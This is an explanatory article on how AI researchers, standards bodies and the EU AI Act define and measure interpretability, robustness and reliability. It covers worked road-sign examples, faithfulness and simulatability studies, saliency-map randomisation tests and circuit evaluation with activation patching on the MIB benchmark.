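# How interpretability, robustness and reliability are defined and measured in AI research

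## What do interpretability, robustness and reliability mean?

Interpretability, robustness and reliability are properties that people want from an artificial intelligence system in addition to good test scores. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Robustness is the degree to which a system's performance holds when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because of an attacker. Reliability is the degree to which a system dependably does its intended job over repeated use and under stated conditions. These are working definitions, and researchers, standards bodies and legislators also use all three words in other senses.

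### How developers train and test a model

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train an image classifier, developers run labelled photographs through it, compare each output with the label, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly so that the average error falls. After many repetitions, they test the classifier on photographs they held back from training.

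A benchmark is a fixed set of such test tasks and a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Researchers read it as a measure of capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks on average. This reading depends on a premise of standard training, which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness*. Standard training minimises average error on a sample and assumes that training and test data come independently from the same source. When that assumption holds, the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the model will do on other kinds of data.

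The accuracy score also does not depend on how the model reached its answers. A classifier that recognises ships by the water around them gets the same credit for a correct answer as one that recognises hulls. Because accuracy is an average over items, it also does not depend on whether the errors are concentrated on a few inputs or spread across all of them.

### Two classifiers with the same score

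In a hypothetical example, two road-sign classifiers are tested on 1,000 photographs, five of each of 200 signs. One is a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions about colour and shape. The other is a deep neural network with millions of parameters. Each gets 900 photographs right, so a benchmark table would show 90% for both.

Engineers compare the interpretability of the two classifiers by studying each one and then predicting its output on the 100 photographs that it misreads. They leave out the other 900 because anyone who can read a road sign could predict those outputs. They can follow the tree's branches by hand, and they correctly predict 80 of its wrong answers, compared with 25 of the network's. The tree is much more interpretable by this measure, although researchers dispute whether predicting a classifier's output amounts to understanding it.

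To measure robustness, the testers paste white patches over the same photographs to imitate snow. The tree relies heavily on colour, and its score falls to 540 correct, while the network's falls only to 855.

Reliability is less straightforward because it depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the tree's 100 errors all come from 20 faded signs, which it misreads in all five photographs, while the network's 100 errors fall on 100 different signs, one photograph each. If a failure means misreading a sign at least once in five photographs, the tree handles 180 of 200 signs without failure (90%) and the network only 100 (50%). If a car takes a majority vote over the five photographs and a failure means a wrong vote, the tree fails on 20 signs and the network on none. The two definitions rank the classifiers in opposite order on the same 1,000 outputs. Average accuracy can't replace either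 measure. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, which would be the expected share of signs read correctly in all five photographs only if errors were independent, and they aren't for either classifier.

### The official definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a vocabulary for the field, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022). It applies to organisations of every type and defines terms for other standards to build on, but sets no thresholds for systems to meet. It has separate clauses on robustness, reliability and explainability, but none on interpretability. It defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that people can understand, and reliability as the "property of consistent intended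 behaviour and results". A draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards repeats this definition of reliability and adds a "reliability level", which measures failure-free operation over a specified period, presumably because the ISO/IEC definition gives no quantity to measure.

ISO/IEC 25059, a companion standard on the quality of AI systems, defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", as quoted by arc42, a software architecture project. No finite set of tests can cover "any circumstances", so the definition describes an ideal rather than a requirement that someone could check.

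The 2022 vocabulary is still the published edition. ISO/IEC's draft amendment to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) covers generative AI and is listed for publication in March 2027. DIN, the German standards institute, gives October 2025 as the start of work on a second amendment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It defines reliability much as engineers do, as performing as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, which is less demanding than the "any circumstances" in ISO/IEC's definition. NIST also distinguishes explainability, which concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, from interpretability, which concerns what its output means given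 the system's purpose. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

The framework divides risk work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation choose its measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) still cites the 2023 text in September 2026, but also describes a newer NIST draft with a four-stage method: state the objectives, build evaluations for the context, apply the measurements, and question the resulting evidence.

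Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article does not define robustness, but it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, with backup or fail-safe plans as one possible means. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. The Act therefore splits what machine learning researchers usually call robustness between two headings, robustness and cybersecurity. In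 a legal analysis, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret both as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not contain the word "reliability"; its closest equivalent is a requirement for consistent performance. Article 13 covers interpretability by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output.

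EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, keeping the wording of Article 15 but changing how it applies. The amending regulation, published on 24 July, lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 for certain products where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. Another new clause, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, treats some systems as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet conditions in a separate EU cybersecurity regulation.

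None of the AI Act's high-risk rules apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Harmonised standards should supply the detail, because a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

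### Where one property stops and another starts

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined". One reason is that researchers disagree about what a robust model should withstand. The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's parameters, Ben Braiek and Khomh's concerns changes in the input data, and Article 15 covers faults in the system and its surroundings. A classifier could withstand any one of these and fail under another. The surveyed papers also differed on which kind of "performance" should hold steady, with some using the word for accuracy and others for running time or precision.

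Authors also differ on which term includes which. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to a later ISO/IEC standard on neural networks (2023). Pan and colleagues, building on work at Princeton, treat robustness as one of six dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability. Ben Braiek and Khomh nearly reverse this by making robustness the broad term. They define it as the ability to maintain "stable and reliable performance" across conditions, and use both reproducibility and explainability as indicators of it.

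A computing dictionary's entry for *robustness* distinguishes it from reliability. A system may be reliable without being robust if it never has to recover from an error, and one that recovers from every error may still be unreliable if it fails to deliver its service on time.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines interpretability as a field of study that aims to make sense of what machine learning systems decide and to build systems whose decisions people can readily follow. CSET treats "explainability" as another name for interpretability, but NIST does not. The difference matters for anyone who counts papers by topic, as CSET has done.

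The engineering tradition offers a way through much of this. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability means something only when it comes with three things:

- a definition of failure, which should cover unacceptable conduct (an unauthorised action, a privacy breach) as well as wrong answers;
- the operating conditions, including the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on, and any attacks it should withstand;
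- evidence, from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards, which lapses once the conditions materially change.

The claim also covers a stated period. On this view, average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The system has failed at its job, even though no single component has obviously broken. They count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person.

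They apply the scheme to self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The data contain 479 failures, defined as disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode, whether or not it crashes. Ranking the companies by raw counts gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile, because they drove very different distances. For Waymo, the estimated monthly trend in the logarithm of the disengagement rate was −0.021, with a corrected standard error of 0.016, too large to distinguish the trend from no change. The uncorrected standard error was 0.011, which would suggest a slight improvement, but it came from a model that assumes evenly scattered events, and the events were more variable than that.

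Whether robustness is part of reliability depends, at least for a given system, on the conditions the developer says it will work in. If those conditions include snow, the road-sign reader's errors in snow are failures of reliability; otherwise, they count only against its robustness.

### From a concept to a number

Measuring a concept such as robustness requires an operational definition, which states the measurement procedure. Ben Braiek and Khomh first describe a model as robust if its predictive performance stays stable when the input data vary. This description cannot be tested because it does not specify which variations count or how much loss still qualifies as stable. They therefore define a model as robust if the changes in a specified set do not push its performance below a permitted level. The tester has to supply both the set of changes and the level, and the permitted loss should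 be much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

Only then comes the metric. One that Ben Braiek and Khomh give is the ratio of accuracy after the change to accuracy before it:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Under artificial snow, the road-sign network scores 85.5/90 = 0.95 and the road-sign tree scores 54/90 = 0.60. If the minimum permitted accuracy is 80%, the network passes and the tree fails. If the minimum is raised to 88%, both fail, although their ratios are unchanged.

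Each step leaves something out. A model that handles white patches in place of snow may still fail in a real blizzard. The ratio omits the original accuracy, so a classifier that gets half its photographs right with or without snow scores a perfect 1.0. A draft ISO/IEC standard on testing neural networks defines a narrower property, "stability", as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", where "perturbation" means any such change. Stability is easy to measure, but a classifier that answers "stop sign" to every photograph is perfectly stable. Researchers call the match between a test and the property it is named after construct validity, which can be very low even when the metric is precise.

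Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't specify which changes a system must withstand or how much loss of performance is tolerable. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The one international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by November 2025 gives only an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls that standard "highly generic" and argues that a single further standard is unlikely to fill the gap, because tests, metrics and thresholds all have to suit the conditions of use, and even a minor change in those conditions can require a very different evaluation.

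## When does an explanation of a model count as a good one?

In the road-sign example, the engineers measured interpretability by trying to predict each classifier's mistakes, so they were defining understanding a model as being able to predict it. Researchers have proposed several other definitions, which differ on whether people should understand the whole model or just one decision, and on whether an explanation has to describe the computation the model actually performed.

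### What the main definitions require

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. It sorted the term's meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is information extracted from a trained model that doesn't necessarily show how the model works.

Transparency can apply at three levels. A whole model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each one has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree covers patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A training algorithm is transparent if researchers can prove that it will settle on a single solution, which they can do for linear models but not for deep networks. Post-hoc explanations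 include written justifications, pictures, and lists of similar past cases. People can explain their own decisions only in this way, since nobody can follow the steps by which a doctor's brain reaches a diagnosis.

Under this scheme, simple types of model are not always interpretable, although people often claim they are. A linear model just adds up weighted inputs, but nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs. Its weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

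Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, count a system as interpretable if someone can explain it, or present it, in terms that people understand. What counts as understandable depends on the audience, so applying this definition requires experiments with people, or at least measures that such experiments have validated. They don't think every system needs explaining. Software that sorts letters by postal code doesn't, because people have tested it thoroughly in use. Explanations are needed when developers can't write down everything they want from a system. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn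 the treatment that kept those patients alive, and the model's accuracy score didn't reveal this danger.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other, and adopts a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" wants to hear that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. People expect one or two causes, not all of them, and find statistics unsatisfying without a cause behind them. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes. On this account, a complete list of a network's parameters explains nothing to most people, and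 the experts who built a model are badly placed to judge whether its explanations help anyone else.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that are simple by design instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. If a separate explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model, so an explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where.

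Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

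$$\text{training error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With λ set to 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Short models also make clerical mistakes less likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a 130-item form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tables of meaningful variables such as age and prior offences. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks are much more accurate. Nobody has built a three-rule model that can replace a large language model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that developers who call a model "inherently interpretable" still have to prove it. Researchers had made that claim about attention, the mechanism by which language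 models weigh different parts of a text, but later experiments cast doubt on it.

### What "mechanistic" means

Instead of building a simpler model, researchers can reverse engineer a large neural network they already have. They call this mechanistic interpretability, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of the term. The narrow technical sense covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model. In a standard example, a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, locate an earlier "A" and work with other heads that pick up whatever followed it. To support a causal claim like this, researchers have to intervene on the model's internals and see whether the output changes. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's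 internals, even one that only reports correlations.

The other two meanings are cultural. Some people use "mechanistic" for any work from a research community that grew up around AI safety, and others use it for all interpretability research. A paper with the word in its title therefore may not test a causal claim. Chris Olah, who coined the term, wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) from the saliency maps that then dominated research on image models.

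Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter definition with four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. A valid explanation must be about the network itself rather than the wider system, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. None of these conditions concerns the reader, so an explanation could meet all four and still fail Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition because it is too long for anyone to follow. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

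### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also set out three ways to test an explanation. The most direct is to have real users do their job with it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without a model's explanations while researchers count the errors. The results are strong evidence of whether the explanations help with that job, but specialists' time is expensive and the experiments are slow. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), natural language processing researchers rarely run them for this reason.

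A cheaper method is to give lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting what a model will do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 1,250 participants guessed what a housing model would predict for each apartment. They were paid $2.50 each, or $3,125 in total. However, results from lay people guessing about apartments may not carry over to doctors.

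The third method uses no human participants. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list, and compare models on it. This requires little beyond computing time, but its construct validity depends on earlier human experiments. A list of three rules counts as more interpretable than a list of thirty only if those experiments have shown that people understand shorter lists better.

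### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible reasons even if they have nothing to do with the model's decision.

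An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be unfaithful to how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a second model, built to explain the first, could match its predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant given that explanation would be wrongly told that the first model had used race.

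Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need an explanation. Measuring how well people perform with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a false explanation can still be useful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation was false.

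Tests of faithfulness need assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature:

- two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way;
- a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them;
- some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, so that deleting the important parts should change the output.

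Rudin's imitation model is a counterexample to the first assumption, at least if the imitation is close enough. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumptions either. They expect every method to fail a strict test somewhere, and recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions.

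Plausibility and faithfulness may often go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between scores for the two in language models' written explanations. The sample was small, though, and a language model rated the plausibility.

### Can people predict the model?

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. An explanation improves it if people predict better after seeing the explanation than before. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations this way with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One of their models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

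In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

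Hase and Bansal never showed students explanations of the inputs they were tested on, because some explanations give away the model's output. They also balanced the model's right and wrong outputs so that students couldn't do well just by knowing the correct answers. The road-sign engineers used only misread photographs for a similar reason.

The study produced 2,166 responses from 39 tests, as some students took part twice. Before seeing explanations, students predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 70.7% for the income data. One of the five explanation methods, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input and shows which features had the most influence. It raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income data (95% confidence interval about ±8.8 points), but by only 1 point on the reviews. A method that shows the most similar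 known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. A combination of four methods raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the income data.

These results support the methods only weakly. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and found two that were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The intervals were wide, so some of the other methods may help moderately.

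The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They gave the combined method 5.1 on the income data, among the highest scores, although it hardly helped them. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict whether an explanation helps, which counts against the many evaluations that rely only on people's opinions of explanations.

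Language models can explain their own answers, and researchers have adapted the counterfactual test to these explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and other language models to predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car when the original question said "a car". Self-explanations helped both groups. The average gain was 30 to 32 percentage points for a weaker judge model but only 15 to 16 for a stronger one, which could already predict many of the answers. The benefit thus depends on the reader as well as the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), explanations that put key sentences from the input into a fixed template were less fluent but substantially more helpful to a judge model.

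### The randomisation test for saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually pixels, that matter most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score $S$ for a class changes as each pixel of the image $x$ changes:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the map would show that outline for any network.

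To find out which maps depend on the model, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, step by step from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, this took 17 steps. After the last step the network retained nothing it had learned, so a map that depends on that learning should look quite different from the original. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

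Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided BackProp and GradCAM maps together. The maps from both failing methods barely changed even when every parameter was random.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result, which depended on whether the tester ignored plus and minus signs in the maps. Suppose four pixels in an image of a white digit on a black background have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the map is 0, 0, 0.8, 0.6. Random gradients of −0.9, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.4 give 0, 0, −0.7, 0.4. Both maps show the digit in the same place because a black pixel contributes zero whatever its gradient is. Similarly,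 in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when they took the signs into account.

A map that fails the test doesn't depend on what the network learned, so engineers can't use it to find faults there, though it may still carry some information about the network's architecture. Passing shows much less, since a method that drew random noise would also pass by producing a different map each time.

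*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, trained and random networks may both highlight it, presumably because there is little else to highlight. The experimenters therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients and Guided BackProp both picked out the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so Guided BackProp passed the test it had failed in 2018. This argument undermines the 2018 ranking of methods, but not the idea of comparing a trained model with a random one. Researchers still use the test, for example on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

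Language researchers had run into a similar problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property such as grammatical structure from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of control to the evaluation itself, removing the explanation instead of the model's training. They had language models stand in for human participants and predict a text classifier's outputs. They used equal numbers of right and wrong classifier outputs, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the stand-ins scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they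 evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations produced only small gains.

A common remedy is to replace the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this can fail by testing an "explanation" that just named the predicted class, for instance "surgeon". It outscored every genuine method of the same type, even though it showed the stand-in model only what the labels meant and nothing about how the classifier worked. They tested four fairly small stand-ins, with up to about 14 billion parameters, and one behaved differently from the rest, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Still, a high score in this kind of test is evidence of a good explanation only if the experimenters also report the stand-in's score without one.

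### Is a definition for one user and one task enough?

Lipton concludes that interpretability is not a single concept and that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should specify a definition. The experiments support this, since LIME helped students with income data but not with film reviews, and the students gave high ratings to explanations that didn't help them.

One view is that a single definition is unnecessary. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition can exist because each field needs something different. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest describing the user and the task. A nurse at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. A rejected loan applicant wants the reason for one decision, but someone checking for discrimination needs the general pattern. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a table to find out which results carry over from one setting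 to another, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and users' measured performance in each cell. They acknowledge that filling it in would be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

Naming a user and a task makes a claim of interpretability testable, much as stating the operating conditions does for reliability. But it isn't enough when the user needs to know the model's actual reasons. By the standard of user performance, the system that highlights punctuation when it is wrong would count as interpretable. A defender of the task-based definition can reasonably answer that a judge's task includes learning the true grounds for a risk score, but then someone has to test the explanation's faithfulness separately from the judge's performance. The judge can read the grounds directly in a three-rule model, but for a neural network, researchers need separate experiments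 to show that an explanation helps the judge and that it is true.

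## How do researchers check an account of a model's internal workings?

Researchers can test a claim about a neural network's internal workings by interfering with the network while it runs. If a group of components performs a particular task, the network should still be able to perform it when researchers disrupt everything outside the group, and should fail when they disrupt the group. These experiments test whether an account is faithful to the network, but not whether people can understand the account.

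### Swapping activations between two inputs

The standard technique is activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an input. Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and correctly continues with "Mary". Researchers write a second input, called the counterfactual, that has a different right answer. Here it could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that the answer is "John". They then take four steps:

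1. They run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it favours "Mary" over "John".
2. They run it on the counterfactual and save its activations.
3. They run it on the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. They record the preference again and compare it with the one from step 1.

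A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the right answer, "Mary", leads "John" by 3 points in the first run. If the lead falls to 1 after the swap, the component was helping to produce the right answer, whereas a rise to 4 would mean the component was hindering it.

Researchers can also insert the component's average activation over many inputs, or zero, instead of a counterfactual value. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mainly uses counterfactual values because a component then only takes values that it produces on some input.

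To test a whole circuit, researchers leave its components unchanged and replace the activations of all the others. Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

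### Scoring a circuit

Until recently, most groups that proposed a new way of finding circuits also chose their own tasks and metrics, so nobody could easily tell whether the new method was better. MIB fixes the tasks, the counterfactuals and the scoring rules, and keeps a private test set. It measures the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ taken from a full network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

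where $m$ is the lead of one answer over the other and $\varnothing$ stands for the network with every component replaced. In the example, $m(N)$ is 3. With everything replaced, the network behaves as if it had read the counterfactual, so $m(\varnothing)$ would be about −3. A circuit that keeps a lead of 2.4 then scores (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.9, which means that it recovers 90% of the difference between the two extremes.

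A larger circuit usually scores higher, and the whole network scores exactly 1. A comparison at a single size could therefore favour one method by accident. MIB asks each method for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and plots faithfulness against the proportion $k$ of connections that the circuit keeps. It summarises the curve in two numbers:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

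The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

MIB needs both CPR and CMD because faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out components that lower the model's preference for "Mary", the lead for "Mary" may grow to 4.8, which gives a score of 1.3. Suppose one method finds circuits that score 0.9 at every size smaller than the whole network, and another finds circuits that score 1.3. The second method does better on CPR (1.3 against 0.9) but worse on CMD (0.3 against 0.1), where lower is better. Researchers can use CPR to learn which components make the model good at a task, and CMD to judge how well a circuit describes everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. Earlier studies used "faithfulness"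 for both aims, and in some of them researchers searched for components with one aim and scored them by the other.

The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, all far smaller than current commercial systems. For circuits, it uses the Mary-and-John task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

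Exact activation patching is slow because it needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs. One version of EAP-IG did best overall, with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 across tasks and models, compared with about 0.7 for connections chosen at random. Exact patching measures what the other methods only estimate, but it did not always have the lowest CMD. It did on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small (0.02), but it scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time. It also tests each connection alone, and the effect of removing several together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

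Methods that use counterfactual values to search for circuits also scored higher than those that use averages. This result is weaker than it looks because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to score the circuits.

### Does the model carry the one?

A circuit shows where a computation happens, and the other part of MIB tests claims about what the model represents there. Researchers write down a simple algorithm the model might be using and say which of the model's activations hold each of the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change to the model's activations, and check whether the two still give the same output.

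In MIB's addition example, the original input is "17+25=" and the counterfactual is "30+47=". The proposed algorithm is the column addition that children learn at school. For 17+25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm writes 2 and carries 1, which makes the tens 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 30+47, the units add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If researchers force the carry in 17+25 to be 0 as well, the tens become 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the algorithm outputs 32.

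They then do the same to the language model. They run it on "17+25=" and overwrite only the activations that supposedly hold the carry, using the values from "30+47=". An output of 32 would be evidence for the claim. An output of 42 would suggest that the model doesn't use those activations for carrying. An output of 77 would suggest that they hold the whole answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. With two random sums, swapping the carry changes the answer only about half the time, so an intervention that did nothing would be right on the other half. Mueller and colleagues therefore chose the addition pairs so that the answer must change in half of them.

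They compared several ways of dividing a model's activations into candidate variables. The simplest uses single neurons, here meaning the individual numbers in an activation vector. Another uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In both cases, training selects which neurons or features to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new directions in the space of activations, guided by the proposed algorithm. The table gives each method's accuracy in Llama-3.1, in per cent, averaged over layers. The city variables come from a set of questions called RAVEL.

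| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Colour questions: letter of the answer | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Science questions: letter of the answer | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
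| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

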